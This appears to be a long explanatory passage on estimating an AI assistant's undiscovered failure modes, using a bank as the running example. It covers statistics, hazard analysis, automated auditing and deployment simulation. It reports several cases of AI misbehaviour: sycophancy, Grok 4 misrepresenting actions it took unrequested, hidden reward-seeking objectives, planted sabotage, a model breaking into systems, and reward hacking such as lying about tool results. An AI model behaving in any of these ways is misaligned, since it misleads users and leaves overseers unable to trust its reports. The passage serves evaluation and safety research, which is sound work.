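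More testing would eventually show which of the pair is more common. Mossel and Ohannessian therefore construct a distribution with such a pair at every level of rarity, each level half as common as the one before, so the problem returns as the sample grows. The proof establishes an error of only about one part in 10,000, occurring with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it does not show that typical estimates are bad.

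The Good–Turing estimate has a small relative error when there are many rare kinds, as with words in a language. The number of kinds that occurred once is a practical guide to the size of this error. With 600 kinds that occurred once and 300 that occurred twice, the typical error would be about 6% of the estimate, compared with 58% for the bank's 6 and 3.

### What counts as one kind

The estimate also depends on how finely staff sort the failures. All the rows below describe the same 60 failures.

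| How staff sort the failures | Kinds that occurred once | Estimate | Conversations a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure is its own kind | 60 | 2% | 200,000 |
| Out-of-date fees split by product, which adds nine kinds that occurred once | 15 | 0.5% | 50,000 |
| The original 14 kinds | 6 | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| Three of the six rare kinds merged into out-of-date fees | 3 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| All failures are one kind | 0 | 0% | 0 |

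Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in data from wearable sensors. They estimated the total probability of situations with too few examples, rather than those with none. This estimate rose as they sorted one set of readings first into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, and finally into 78 combinations that included the intensity of movement. In a set of 275 hospital admissions, they estimated that situations with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the probability. Such a figure is hard to interpret without the sorting rule, because fine enough categories would separate almost every patient from the others.

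The bank could sensibly count two failures as the same kind if one test would catch both, since it wants to know what its tests would miss. It should write this rule down before anyone sorts the failures, because a team under pressure to launch could otherwise halve the estimate by merging a few categories.

### What the sample and the reviewers must provide

The conversations have to be a random sample of real use. The bank's logs contain no conversations with strangers from the public website, so the 0.2% doesn't account for kinds of failure that only strangers would cause. Transcripts from testers who deliberately provoke failures don't qualify either, because they reflect what testers think to try rather than what customers usually do.

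Duplicates can make the estimate too low. If a customer asks the same question twice and gets the same strange answer, a kind that should have been counted once is counted twice and is no longer included in s. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that public bug archives inflate s, because most defects are reported once however many users encounter them. They recommend automatically recording how many users each defect affects. Archives lack this information, so they tested their method only on artificial data.

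The estimate also depends on reviewers recognising new kinds of failure. Suppose 30 of the conversations contained false confirmations that a card was blocked. Staff who read the transcripts without checking the bank's records would mark all 30 as free of failures. The false confirmations would add nothing to s, so the estimate would be the same as if they had never happened. Böhme's guarantee likewise covers only faults that the testing software can detect.

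### Capture–recapture

If the bank worries that its reviewers miss failures, it can compare what two of them find. The method comes from wildlife biology, and a security column published by USENIX explains it with frogs in a pond. Biologists catch some frogs, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the population.

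Suppose two reviewers read all 3,000 transcripts separately. The first finds 12 kinds of failure, the second finds 10, and 8 kinds are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If she found the same share of all the kinds present, her 10 are two thirds of the total, so there are 15:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The reviewers found 14 different kinds of failure between them, so they have probably both missed about one. Chapman's correction for small counts, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives an estimated total of 14.9. This estimate covers only failures in the transcripts, so the bank still needs the missing mass for kinds that never occurred in the tests.

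Software inspectors have used capture-recapture since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's findings as one catch, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). False alarms make the estimate too high. If the first reviewer correctly lists all 15 kinds of failure and the second reports 10 kinds, two of which are false alarms, the lists share 8 kinds and the formula gives 15 × 10 / 8, or about 19.

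The error is more dangerous when the reviewers tend to notice the same things. Suppose the transcripts contain 20 kinds of failure. Both reviewers always find the ten obvious kinds, and each has a one-in-five chance of finding each of the ten subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 12 kinds, and about 10.4 are on both lists, so the formula estimates a total of 13.8. Since the reviewers together have found an average of 13.6 different kinds, the bank would conclude that almost none were left, when more than six remained undiscovered.

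Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a way to estimate how many actions AI agents took when several logs were all incomplete. A separate ledger kept the true number, which was between 316 and 353 per run in the main experiment. Theodoro interrupted the programs that forwarded the logs, so that on average 7% of actions were missing from every record except the ledger. Comparing the activity logs with the traces that actions left in the system's final state gave a 95% interval that contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs (97%). Technical faults spoiled another 23 runs, and counting those as misses lowers the share to 90%.

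When Theodoro compared only the two activity logs with each other, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. The same outages had hit both logs, so they had lost many of the same actions. In a separate simulation, the logs lost records a fifth more often for actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Nothing in the output revealed the problem, so the bank has to judge its reviewers' independence by how they work. A complaints clerk and a security engineer would make a better pair than two graders with the same checklist or two copies of one language model.

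### Uses on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, mostly to answer narrower questions than the bank's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the Good–Turing idea to facts in training data that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the training examples contain such a fact that occurs only once, a well-calibrated model will get facts of this kind wrong at least about a fifth of the time, provided that the training set is large and each question has many plausible wrong answers.

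*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) illustrates the method with a model's answers to one question. Fifteen answers about which oil producer is a close ally of the United States had six different meanings, three of which occurred only once. The estimated chance of a new meaning was therefore 3/15, or 20%, against a "true" value of 21% that the researchers had partly assumed. With so few answers, a fourth meaning that occurred only once would have raised the estimate to 27%. The paper's remedy pulls unstable estimates towards 50%, and here it gave 20.4%.

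Theodoro cites two uses of capture–recapture with reviewers. One estimated how complete a language model's security audit was by treating different audit approaches as separate captures. The other used language models as judges to count labelling errors, but its intervals, though valid, were too wide to improve on a simple count.

Most research on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, does not measure how much failure remains undiscovered. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots how many attack strategies testers must try before an AI agent first assists with a given harmful request. This shows how quickly an attacker is likely to get a result the testers had already defined, but it does not estimate the probability of kinds of failure they had not listed.

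*The Architecture of Errors* (2026), which comes closer to the bank's problem, proposes that the number of named failure modes in one field grows with the logarithm of the number of hard failures that people have examined. If so, examining ten times as many failures makes the next one about ten times less likely to be of a new kind. Under the main alternative, in which the number of modes grows roughly with the square root, that chance falls only about threefold. The paper postulates the logarithmic growth and says that the decisive measurement, a count of the modes found in larger and larger samples from one deployment, is still missing. The bank could start such a count from its own records by plotting how many of the 14 kinds had appeared after 10, 20, 40 and 60 failures.

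## Looking for failures nobody has listed

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why none of the tests stopped the release.

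The model generally did well on automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but it had no release test for it and had not explicitly asked these staff to look for it. It gave the good test results more weight than the staff's unease and released the model.

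The A/B test was badly suited to catching the update's sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Sycophancy could therefore raise the test score. The update's new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had the same weakness. OpenAI had tested each change in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. It now believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

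By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, so that the rate of this failure can be measured. To address failures that still have no test, OpenAI also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is a tester's impression, to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early.

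OpenAI's staff had already thought of sycophancy as a risk, but nobody had written a test for it. Safety engineers have methods for systematically identifying such risks before there is anything to test.

### Failure-mode tables

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts of a system and works forward to the harm they could cause. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes the steps. A team decides what the analysis will cover, lists the ways each part could fail, and works out the causes and effects. It then rates each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings to get a priority number. Here is one row of an FMEA table for the bank's assistant.

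| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-blocking function | The request waits in a queue | The card system is busy | The customer thinks the card is blocked while a thief uses it | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

A team that wrote this row would have had a good chance of thinking of false confirmations before a tester came across one.

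The priority number is less useful than the rest of the row. If the team gives out-of-date fees a severity of 3, a frequency of 8 and a detection difficulty of 8, that failure scores 192, the same as the stolen card. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the ratings only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings makes no mathematical sense. One extra point of severity would add 24 to the stolen card's score and 64 to the score for out-of-date fees. The bank would do better to use the table as a list of failures and examine every severe one, whatever its score.

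### Unsafe control actions

Some accidents happen even though every part works as intended. A team can look for these with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that treats safety as a problem of control. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of who controls what. At the bank, the diagram would show the assistant sending commands to the card system, staff taking over from the assistant, and a product team writing the assistant's instructions.

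The team then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are usually four possibilities. For the command "block this card", they might look like this:

- The assistant doesn't send the command, although the customer has reported a theft.
- It sends the command when it shouldn't, for example because a vengeful former partner asked for it.
- It sends the command too late, after ten minutes of identity questions.
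- It stops too soon, blocking the plastic card but not the copy on the customer's stolen phone.

The last step is to explain how each of these could come about. In the first, a clearly upset customer writes that someone has stolen her bag. The assistant follows its rule for distressed customers and passes her to a clerk. The clerk sees that she has already told the assistant about the theft and assumes that the assistant has blocked her card. Nothing has broken, so a table of broken parts could easily leave this out. The remedy is to record in every handover whether the card is blocked.

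*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published safety argument for AI agents and found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extended the control diagram to cover the development of a machine-learning model, including its data. The bank could use a similar extension to catch a missing command from the product team to the assistant, such as the failure to update the assistant's instructions when the overdraft fee rose in January.

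Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backward to its causes. They had 21 students analyse the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students found more distinct safety requirements with STPA than with either of the other methods, but STPA took these beginners longer. The experiment did not compare the requirements with real accidents, so it can't show how much any method missed.

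### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, applies similar thinking to driving. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, either because the design can't cope with a situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Here is an example from each of its four groups of scenarios.

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An empty motorway in daylight | Low sun that dazzles the camera |
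| **Unknown** | Odd scenes that nobody has considered but the car would handle well | A sculpture made of traffic lights, before any engineer has thought of one |

Engineers deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the design or restricting the system's use, for instance by making the car hand over to the driver in low sun. They then test the scenario again and, if the car handles it safely, reclassify it as known and harmless. They first have to find unknown hazardous scenarios, which they look for using hazard analysis, randomised simulations and long drives on varied roads.

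Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios directly, so a manufacturer can only argue that few are left, for example because its exploration rarely turns up anything new. Estimates of missing mass rest on the same reasoning. New scenarios also keep appearing. The National Academies report points out that systems used in an open world will meet new objects, vehicles or diseases even under the conditions they were designed for. It concludes that their developers need a permanent process for collecting data on each novelty and retraining.

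### What hazard analyses miss

The best check on a hazard analysis would be to compare its list with everything that went wrong over the system's lifetime. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that such studies are hard to carry out. Hospitals have done smaller studies of this kind.

Shebl and colleagues had teams at two English teaching hospitals list the ways treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong. The researchers then compared the lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine of the incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams' frequency ratings also bore little relation to how often each failure appeared in the reports. Incident reports are themselves incomplete, so the true share of unlisted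 failures could be higher or lower. Ratings also vary from person to person. When staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately scored 34 ways lung treatment could fail, their ratings for half of them differed by more than 5 points on severity, frequency or detection, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two analyses of the same group of clinics for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Five staff spent six hours on a version of FMEA and found 72 risks. Five others with matching jobs spent two hours on structured brainstorming and found 61. Of the 72 risks, 16 had a full match on the other list, 14 had a partial match and 42 had none. The researchers used capture–recapture to estimate that about 190 risks existed,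 which would leave about 80 on neither list.

Even 190 may be too low, because both groups missed some of the same problems. They worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only what the clinic controlled. Both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had found to be a key problem. Neither group mentioned needle safety. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left this off the final list because it did not fit the method.

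The bank could make the same mistake if its diagram ended with the assistant's replies and left out what customers do next. The bank could ask two groups to draw their own diagrams, and keep a separate list of every worry that doesn't fit the form. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems with machine-learned parts, describes how to alternate between working forward from mistakes and backward from accidents, but says that no technique can guarantee a complete list of failures.

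### Paying people to find confident errors

Once a system is running, people can also search for failures directly. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied a program that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Such pages are rare. If they make up 1 page in 1,000 and the program misses 5% of them, a checker must read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. Checking the pages the program is unsure about is faster, but it finds errors that the program's low confidence already hinted at. The researchers wanted to find the errors the program made with high confidence.

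The researchers offered workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 1 cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that the program misclassified. The first design failed because workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers mostly sent in harmless pages that the program had wrongly flagged, since these were easier to find. Some sent random pages and insisted that the program was wrong about them. The final design made finding missed hate speech a separate task and paid more for errors that the program had made with higher confidence.

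In the hate-speech task, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly across the program's confidence levels. For a second program, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The comparison probably favours the workers, because they saw how the program classified each page before submitting it and could drop pages that hadn't exposed an error. None of these percentages measures how often the programs fail in ordinary use.

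The kinds of error are more informative than the counts. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the program had classified a bad page as harmless with complete confidence. The researchers also trained one model on the workers' errors and another on the errors from the random sample, then tested each on the other set. Both did poorly, so the workers had found kinds of failure that the usual checks had missed.

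### Searching where errors cluster

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to automate the choice of what to check. Its example is a model trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. The model can classify all of these pictures correctly by colour alone, so it will confidently call a white dog a cat. Such errors cluster, so finding one misclassified white dog is a reason to look for others.

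The method needs only the model's answers and confidence scores, plus a person who can give the right answer a limited number of times.

1. Choose the answer whose errors matter most, and collect every input to which the model gave that answer confidently. In the experiments, "confidently" meant a score above 65%.
2. Sort these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group gets a short description, such as "contains the word *bag* but not the word *card*".
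3. Have the person check one random input from each group.
4. From then on, give each group a score, check a random input from the group with the highest score, and update the scores.

In simplified form, the score after t checks in total, n of them in this group, is

share of checks that found an error + √(2 ln t / n)

The second term is large for groups the person has hardly looked at. Rules like this are called bandit algorithms, after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos. A gambler with many slot machines must divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and those he has barely tried.

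Suppose the bank applies this to messages that the assistant confidently sorted as "lost card". After 30 checks, three groups might have these scores.

| Group | Checked | Errors | Share of errors | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

The next check goes to group C, even though no errors have been found there. If that check and one more also find no errors, C's score falls to 1.32 and the search moves to B.

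The full version subtracts a penalty for the person's time. It also accounts for how each check removes one of a group's unchecked messages, which changes the share of errors among the rest. A result from when a group had 50 unchecked messages counts half as much once 25 are left.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on film reviews, on sentences that were either factual or opinionated, on Amazon reviews and on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. It did better than the competing bandit rules on three of the four, but one of those rules did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. With the pictures, it repeatedly sampled groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and sampled white cats, which the model had seen in training, less often. The conditions were favourable because in three of the four cases the researchers had created the gaps themselves by removing certain examples from the training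 data. They acknowledge that the method can do no better than a blind search unless errors form clusters that the recorded features can distinguish.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, point out that the bandit rule gives every error equal value, so once it finds a group with many errors it keeps collecting near-copies. When they ran the best possible bandit strategy on the cat and dog pictures, most of the first five errors were similar tabby cats near a cage. They instead measure how well the errors found so far represent all the confident answers. Each answer counts according to its similarity to the nearest known error, multiplied by the model's confidence. The first error of a new kind therefore adds much more than another tabby near a cage, which adds almost nothing. Their search beat the bandit methods by this measure on reconstructions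 of the same four datasets. Their goal suits a release decision better, because the bank needs to know how many failure modes there are more than it needs further examples of one it has already found.

### Finding weak slices of the data

If people have already graded the outputs, a program can look for weak slices, which are subsets of the data that share a stated feature and have an unusually high failure rate. The program calculates the failure rate for subsets defined by features such as topic, language, length and time of day, alone and in combination. It reports the subsets that are large enough to matter and have a failure rate well above the average.

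Suppose a program searches slices of a bank's test conversations and finds a minor failure in 8 of the 100 about student overdrafts, compared with 2% overall. If the true failure rate for these conversations were also 2%, 8 or more failures would occur in about one in 1,000 such slices. But a program that tries 2,000 slices of this size would find about two results this striking by chance. The bank should therefore treat the slice as a lead and test it on new conversations about student overdrafts.

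A basic search can only use features that somebody recorded. Later tools group inputs by features that a neural network has learned, then have a language model describe what each group has in common. No version of the search can find a failure that the graders overlooked. If they marked false confirmations as successes, those conversations raise the measured success rate of their slice.

Lakkaraju's and Attenberg's experiments used classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, and the figures they reported are now mainly of historical interest. A current language model can go wrong gradually over a long conversation, or while using tools, and there may be no single right answer to check its output against.

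### Using one language model to audit another

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used language models to search for unlisted failures. In October of that year, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this that audits a model in four stages.

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore.
2. An auditor model turns this into a full scenario and acts it out with the model under test, the target. As Anthropic describes it, the auditor can write the target's instructions, send it messages, invent tools and make up their results. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
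3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on a list of qualities, such as deception of the user.
4. People read the most interesting transcripts and revise the seeds.

The bank might write the seed "a customer with a stolen card demands confirmation while the card system is slow". The auditor would play both the angry customer and the slow card system. Because the auditor invents the card system's replies, the transcript would show whether the card was blocked when the assistant said it was.

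Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seeds. The audits drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and help with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed once, giving 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. In its transcripts, it repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the Grok result shows why reading transcripts is useful, because a deception score alone would not have revealed this sequence.

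The scores are useful for comparing models on the same seeds, but they are not failure rates. They depend on how many of the seeds give the target a chance to misbehave, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. A score of 0.1 for deception in these audits therefore does not mean that the model deceives one user in ten.

People also choose the seeds and the qualities to be scored, so the search is most thorough for the kinds of failure they have already imagined. It can still find others because the auditor improvises. An earlier Anthropic agent found the "spiritual bliss" state, a tendency of some long conversations with Claude to drift towards spiritual themes, which few people would have listed in a failure-mode table.

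Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to check whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see its results as neutral. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs audits with a model's real instructions and software, to simulate deployment more realistically.

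However, realism can weaken a search. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic made the scenarios less obviously artificial, partly by placing the opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation and surrounding them with mundane material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some models had missed the opportunities. A model that scores lower for this reason might still behave badly if it noticed the opportunity.

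### Testing the search itself

An audit may find nothing because the system is sound or because the audit is poor. To tell which, the bank needs to know the audit's sensitivity, the probability that it would find a flaw if there were one. Researchers measure this by planting flaws and counting how many the auditors find without being told what they are.

Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the programs that score answers during training would reward. The model had learned about errors in those programs. Four teams investigated it without knowing about the objective. After a period of open exploration, they were given one of the model's 52 resulting habits as a clue and had to explain its cause. Three teams succeeded. The fourth had more limited access to the model, which suggests that an outside auditor with only a chat window may be much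 less likely than the developer to find such an objective.

AI auditors have had mixed results. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that a single investigating agent found the root cause in an intentionally misaligned model only 10% to 13% of the time. Combining the findings of several investigations raised this to 42%. Anthropic reports that a different agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Ten is a small sample, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 35% to 93%.

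*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test set of 56 models, each with a planted behaviour such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation. The set includes only 14 different behaviours, so the sample for judging which kinds of flaw an auditor can find is closer to 14 than to 56.

A search that flags every model would catch every planted flaw, so a fair test must also include sound models. In one trial, Anthropic gave a human auditor and an automated agent five models and asked which ones would sabotage work. Three had learned to do so and two were benign. The three had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so any success rate from such a trial is an optimistic estimate of how well auditors would do against a model that conceals its behaviour.

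The sensitivity determines how much an empty search should reassure anyone. Suppose the bank believes there is a probability q that its assistant has some serious flaw, and it runs a search with sensitivity s that never raises false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the probability of the flaw becomes

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

The table shows the result when the bank starts at 30%.

| Sensitivity of the search | Probability of the flaw after an empty search |
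|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 42% | 20% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 95% | 2% |

Finding no failures with the weakest of these methods barely changes the bank's belief. If nobody has measured the method's sensitivity, the bank can't tell which row applies, even after testing many scenarios without finding a failure.

The bank could measure its own testers' sensitivity by preparing ten copies of the assistant, each with one harmful change to its instructions or tools, and mixing them with a few unaltered copies. If the testers found all ten flaws and raised no false alarms, their sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, by the same calculation as for a clean record. At that sensitivity, a later search that found nothing would reduce the 30% to about 10%. These figures would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, so the bank should ask people outside the test team, such as complaints staff or an outside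 security firm, to choose which flaws to plant.

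## When the tests differ from real use

The bank's 2% rate of minor failures, its 0.1% upper bound on serious ones and its estimate of undiscovered kinds of failure all apply to conversations like those in its old chat logs. So do its confidence thresholds and its conformal sets, which lose their guarantee when new messages come from a different source. If customers use the assistant differently, any of these numbers could be badly wrong. The error bounds account only for chance, not for a change in how customers use the assistant.

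### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers sort distribution shifts by what changes between the tests and real use.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of messages | The right response to each message | More questions about payments abroad in summer |
| Label shift | How common each kind of request is | What messages of each kind look like | More stolen cards after a wave of thefts |
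| Concept shift | The right response to a message | The messages | A higher overdraft fee from January |

The bank can calculate the effect of some covariate shifts in advance. Suppose 300 of its 3,000 test conversations were about payments abroad, and 24 of those contained a minor failure, a rate of 8%. The other 2,700 contained 36, a rate of 1.3%. If payments abroad grow from 10% to 30% of conversations in July, the overall rate becomes 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 1.3%, or about 3.3%. That is 330,000 minor failures a month instead of 200,000, even though the failure rate for each type of conversation is unchanged.

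This calculation requires test conversations from every group. The bank has none from strangers on its public website, so it has no failure rate to use for that group. Reweighting also doesn't help after the overdraft fee changes, because the old marks are then wrong and staff have to mark the answers again.

The release itself can also cause a shift. Customers who find that the assistant handles simple requests in seconds may start bringing it complicated ones that they used to take to a branch.

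### Models that score the same and behave differently

A shift can also make two models perform differently even though they looked equally good in the tests. Suppose the old chat form printed the customer's account type above every message. One version of the assistant learns to work out the right fee from what the customer writes, and another learns to rely on the printed account type. Both quote the right fee in 98% of the test conversations, because the two clues always agree in the logs. The public website doesn't print the account type, so the second version can't quote the fee reliably there.

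This is called underspecification. The data don't determine which of several equally good-looking solutions training will produce. More conversations from the same logs won't reveal the difference, but the bank could find it quickly by deleting the top line from 100 test conversations and running both versions again.

Anthropic ran into something similar while training Claude Mythos 5. It trained one version on tasks that taught the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when a task was impossible. For a second version, Anthropic left these tasks out and also discouraged unnecessary questions. It chose the second version, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs.

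Mythos 5 later broke into real computer systems during a test. Anthropic then measured how readily its models argued their way around evidence or rules, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, while a comparison version with more of the special tasks averaged 2.8. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

The bank can learn something by running two versions on new questions, even before anyone marks the answers. Suppose each question has one right answer and the versions conflict on 10% of strangers' questions. At least one version is wrong on each of those, so their error rates must add up to at least 10%. Agreement is less informative because both versions may give the same wrong answer.

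### Estimating accuracy without marked answers

After launch, the bank will have millions of messages but almost no marked answers. To calculate the assistant's accuracy from the messages and its responses alone, the bank must make an assumption about what has changed.

Suppose the assistant flags messages that report a stolen card. In tests, 1% of messages were such reports. The assistant caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the other messages, so it flagged 2.9% of messages in total. After launch it flags 10.8%. Here are two possible explanations.

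| | More thefts | A news story about card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that report a real theft | 10% | 1% |
| Real thefts flagged | 90% | 90% |
| Other messages flagged | 2% | 10% |
| All messages flagged | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Messages handled wrongly | 2.8% | 10% |

In the second case, nervous customers who still have their cards write messages that look like theft reports. The messages and flags could be identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only those would give the same accuracy for both and be wrong for at least one. If the bank assumes label shift, meaning that thefts have become more common but reports still look as they did, it can calculate the 2.8%, but it can't tell from the data whether that assumption is true.

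A few labelled examples can tell the two cases apart. If the bank called 20 of the flagged customers, about 17 would have had a card stolen in the first case and about two in the second.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers can reduce the shift by taking their test inputs from recent use, an approach called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), published by OpenAI in June 2026, describes the approach in five steps.

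1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every known kind of misbehaviour, count how often each occurs in the replies, and record these rates as forecasts.
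5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of failure, such as hateful content and lying about the results of a tool. They used conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and anything with a file attached.

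The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, but the team made the final ones after release. It registered a first set on March 6, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. For the earlier models, the team ran the simulation retrospectively.

They compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremist content. No model had produced any in response to those prompts, so they predicted no change.

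The result is encouraging, but it rests on just 13 cases, only four of which come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparable cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the forecast for the bank were 200,000 minor failures a month, an error of that size would put the true figure at about 130,000 or 300,000, which is close enough to plan staffing.

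But the simulation did not beat assuming that the new model will fail exactly as often as the last one, which takes much less work. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but it was no better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. The table shows some of the reasons, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

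| Failure | Last model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It did much worse than repeating the old rate on fabricated facts, and these two results nearly cancelled out in the average score. With calculator hacking excluded, the two methods would have scored almost the same overall. Repeating the old rates works well when little changes, but it can never give a developer advance warning of a change.

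### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic and acts as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training in ways its developers did not intend. The simulation forecast that the behavior would become about one-sixth as common in GPT-5.4. It became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

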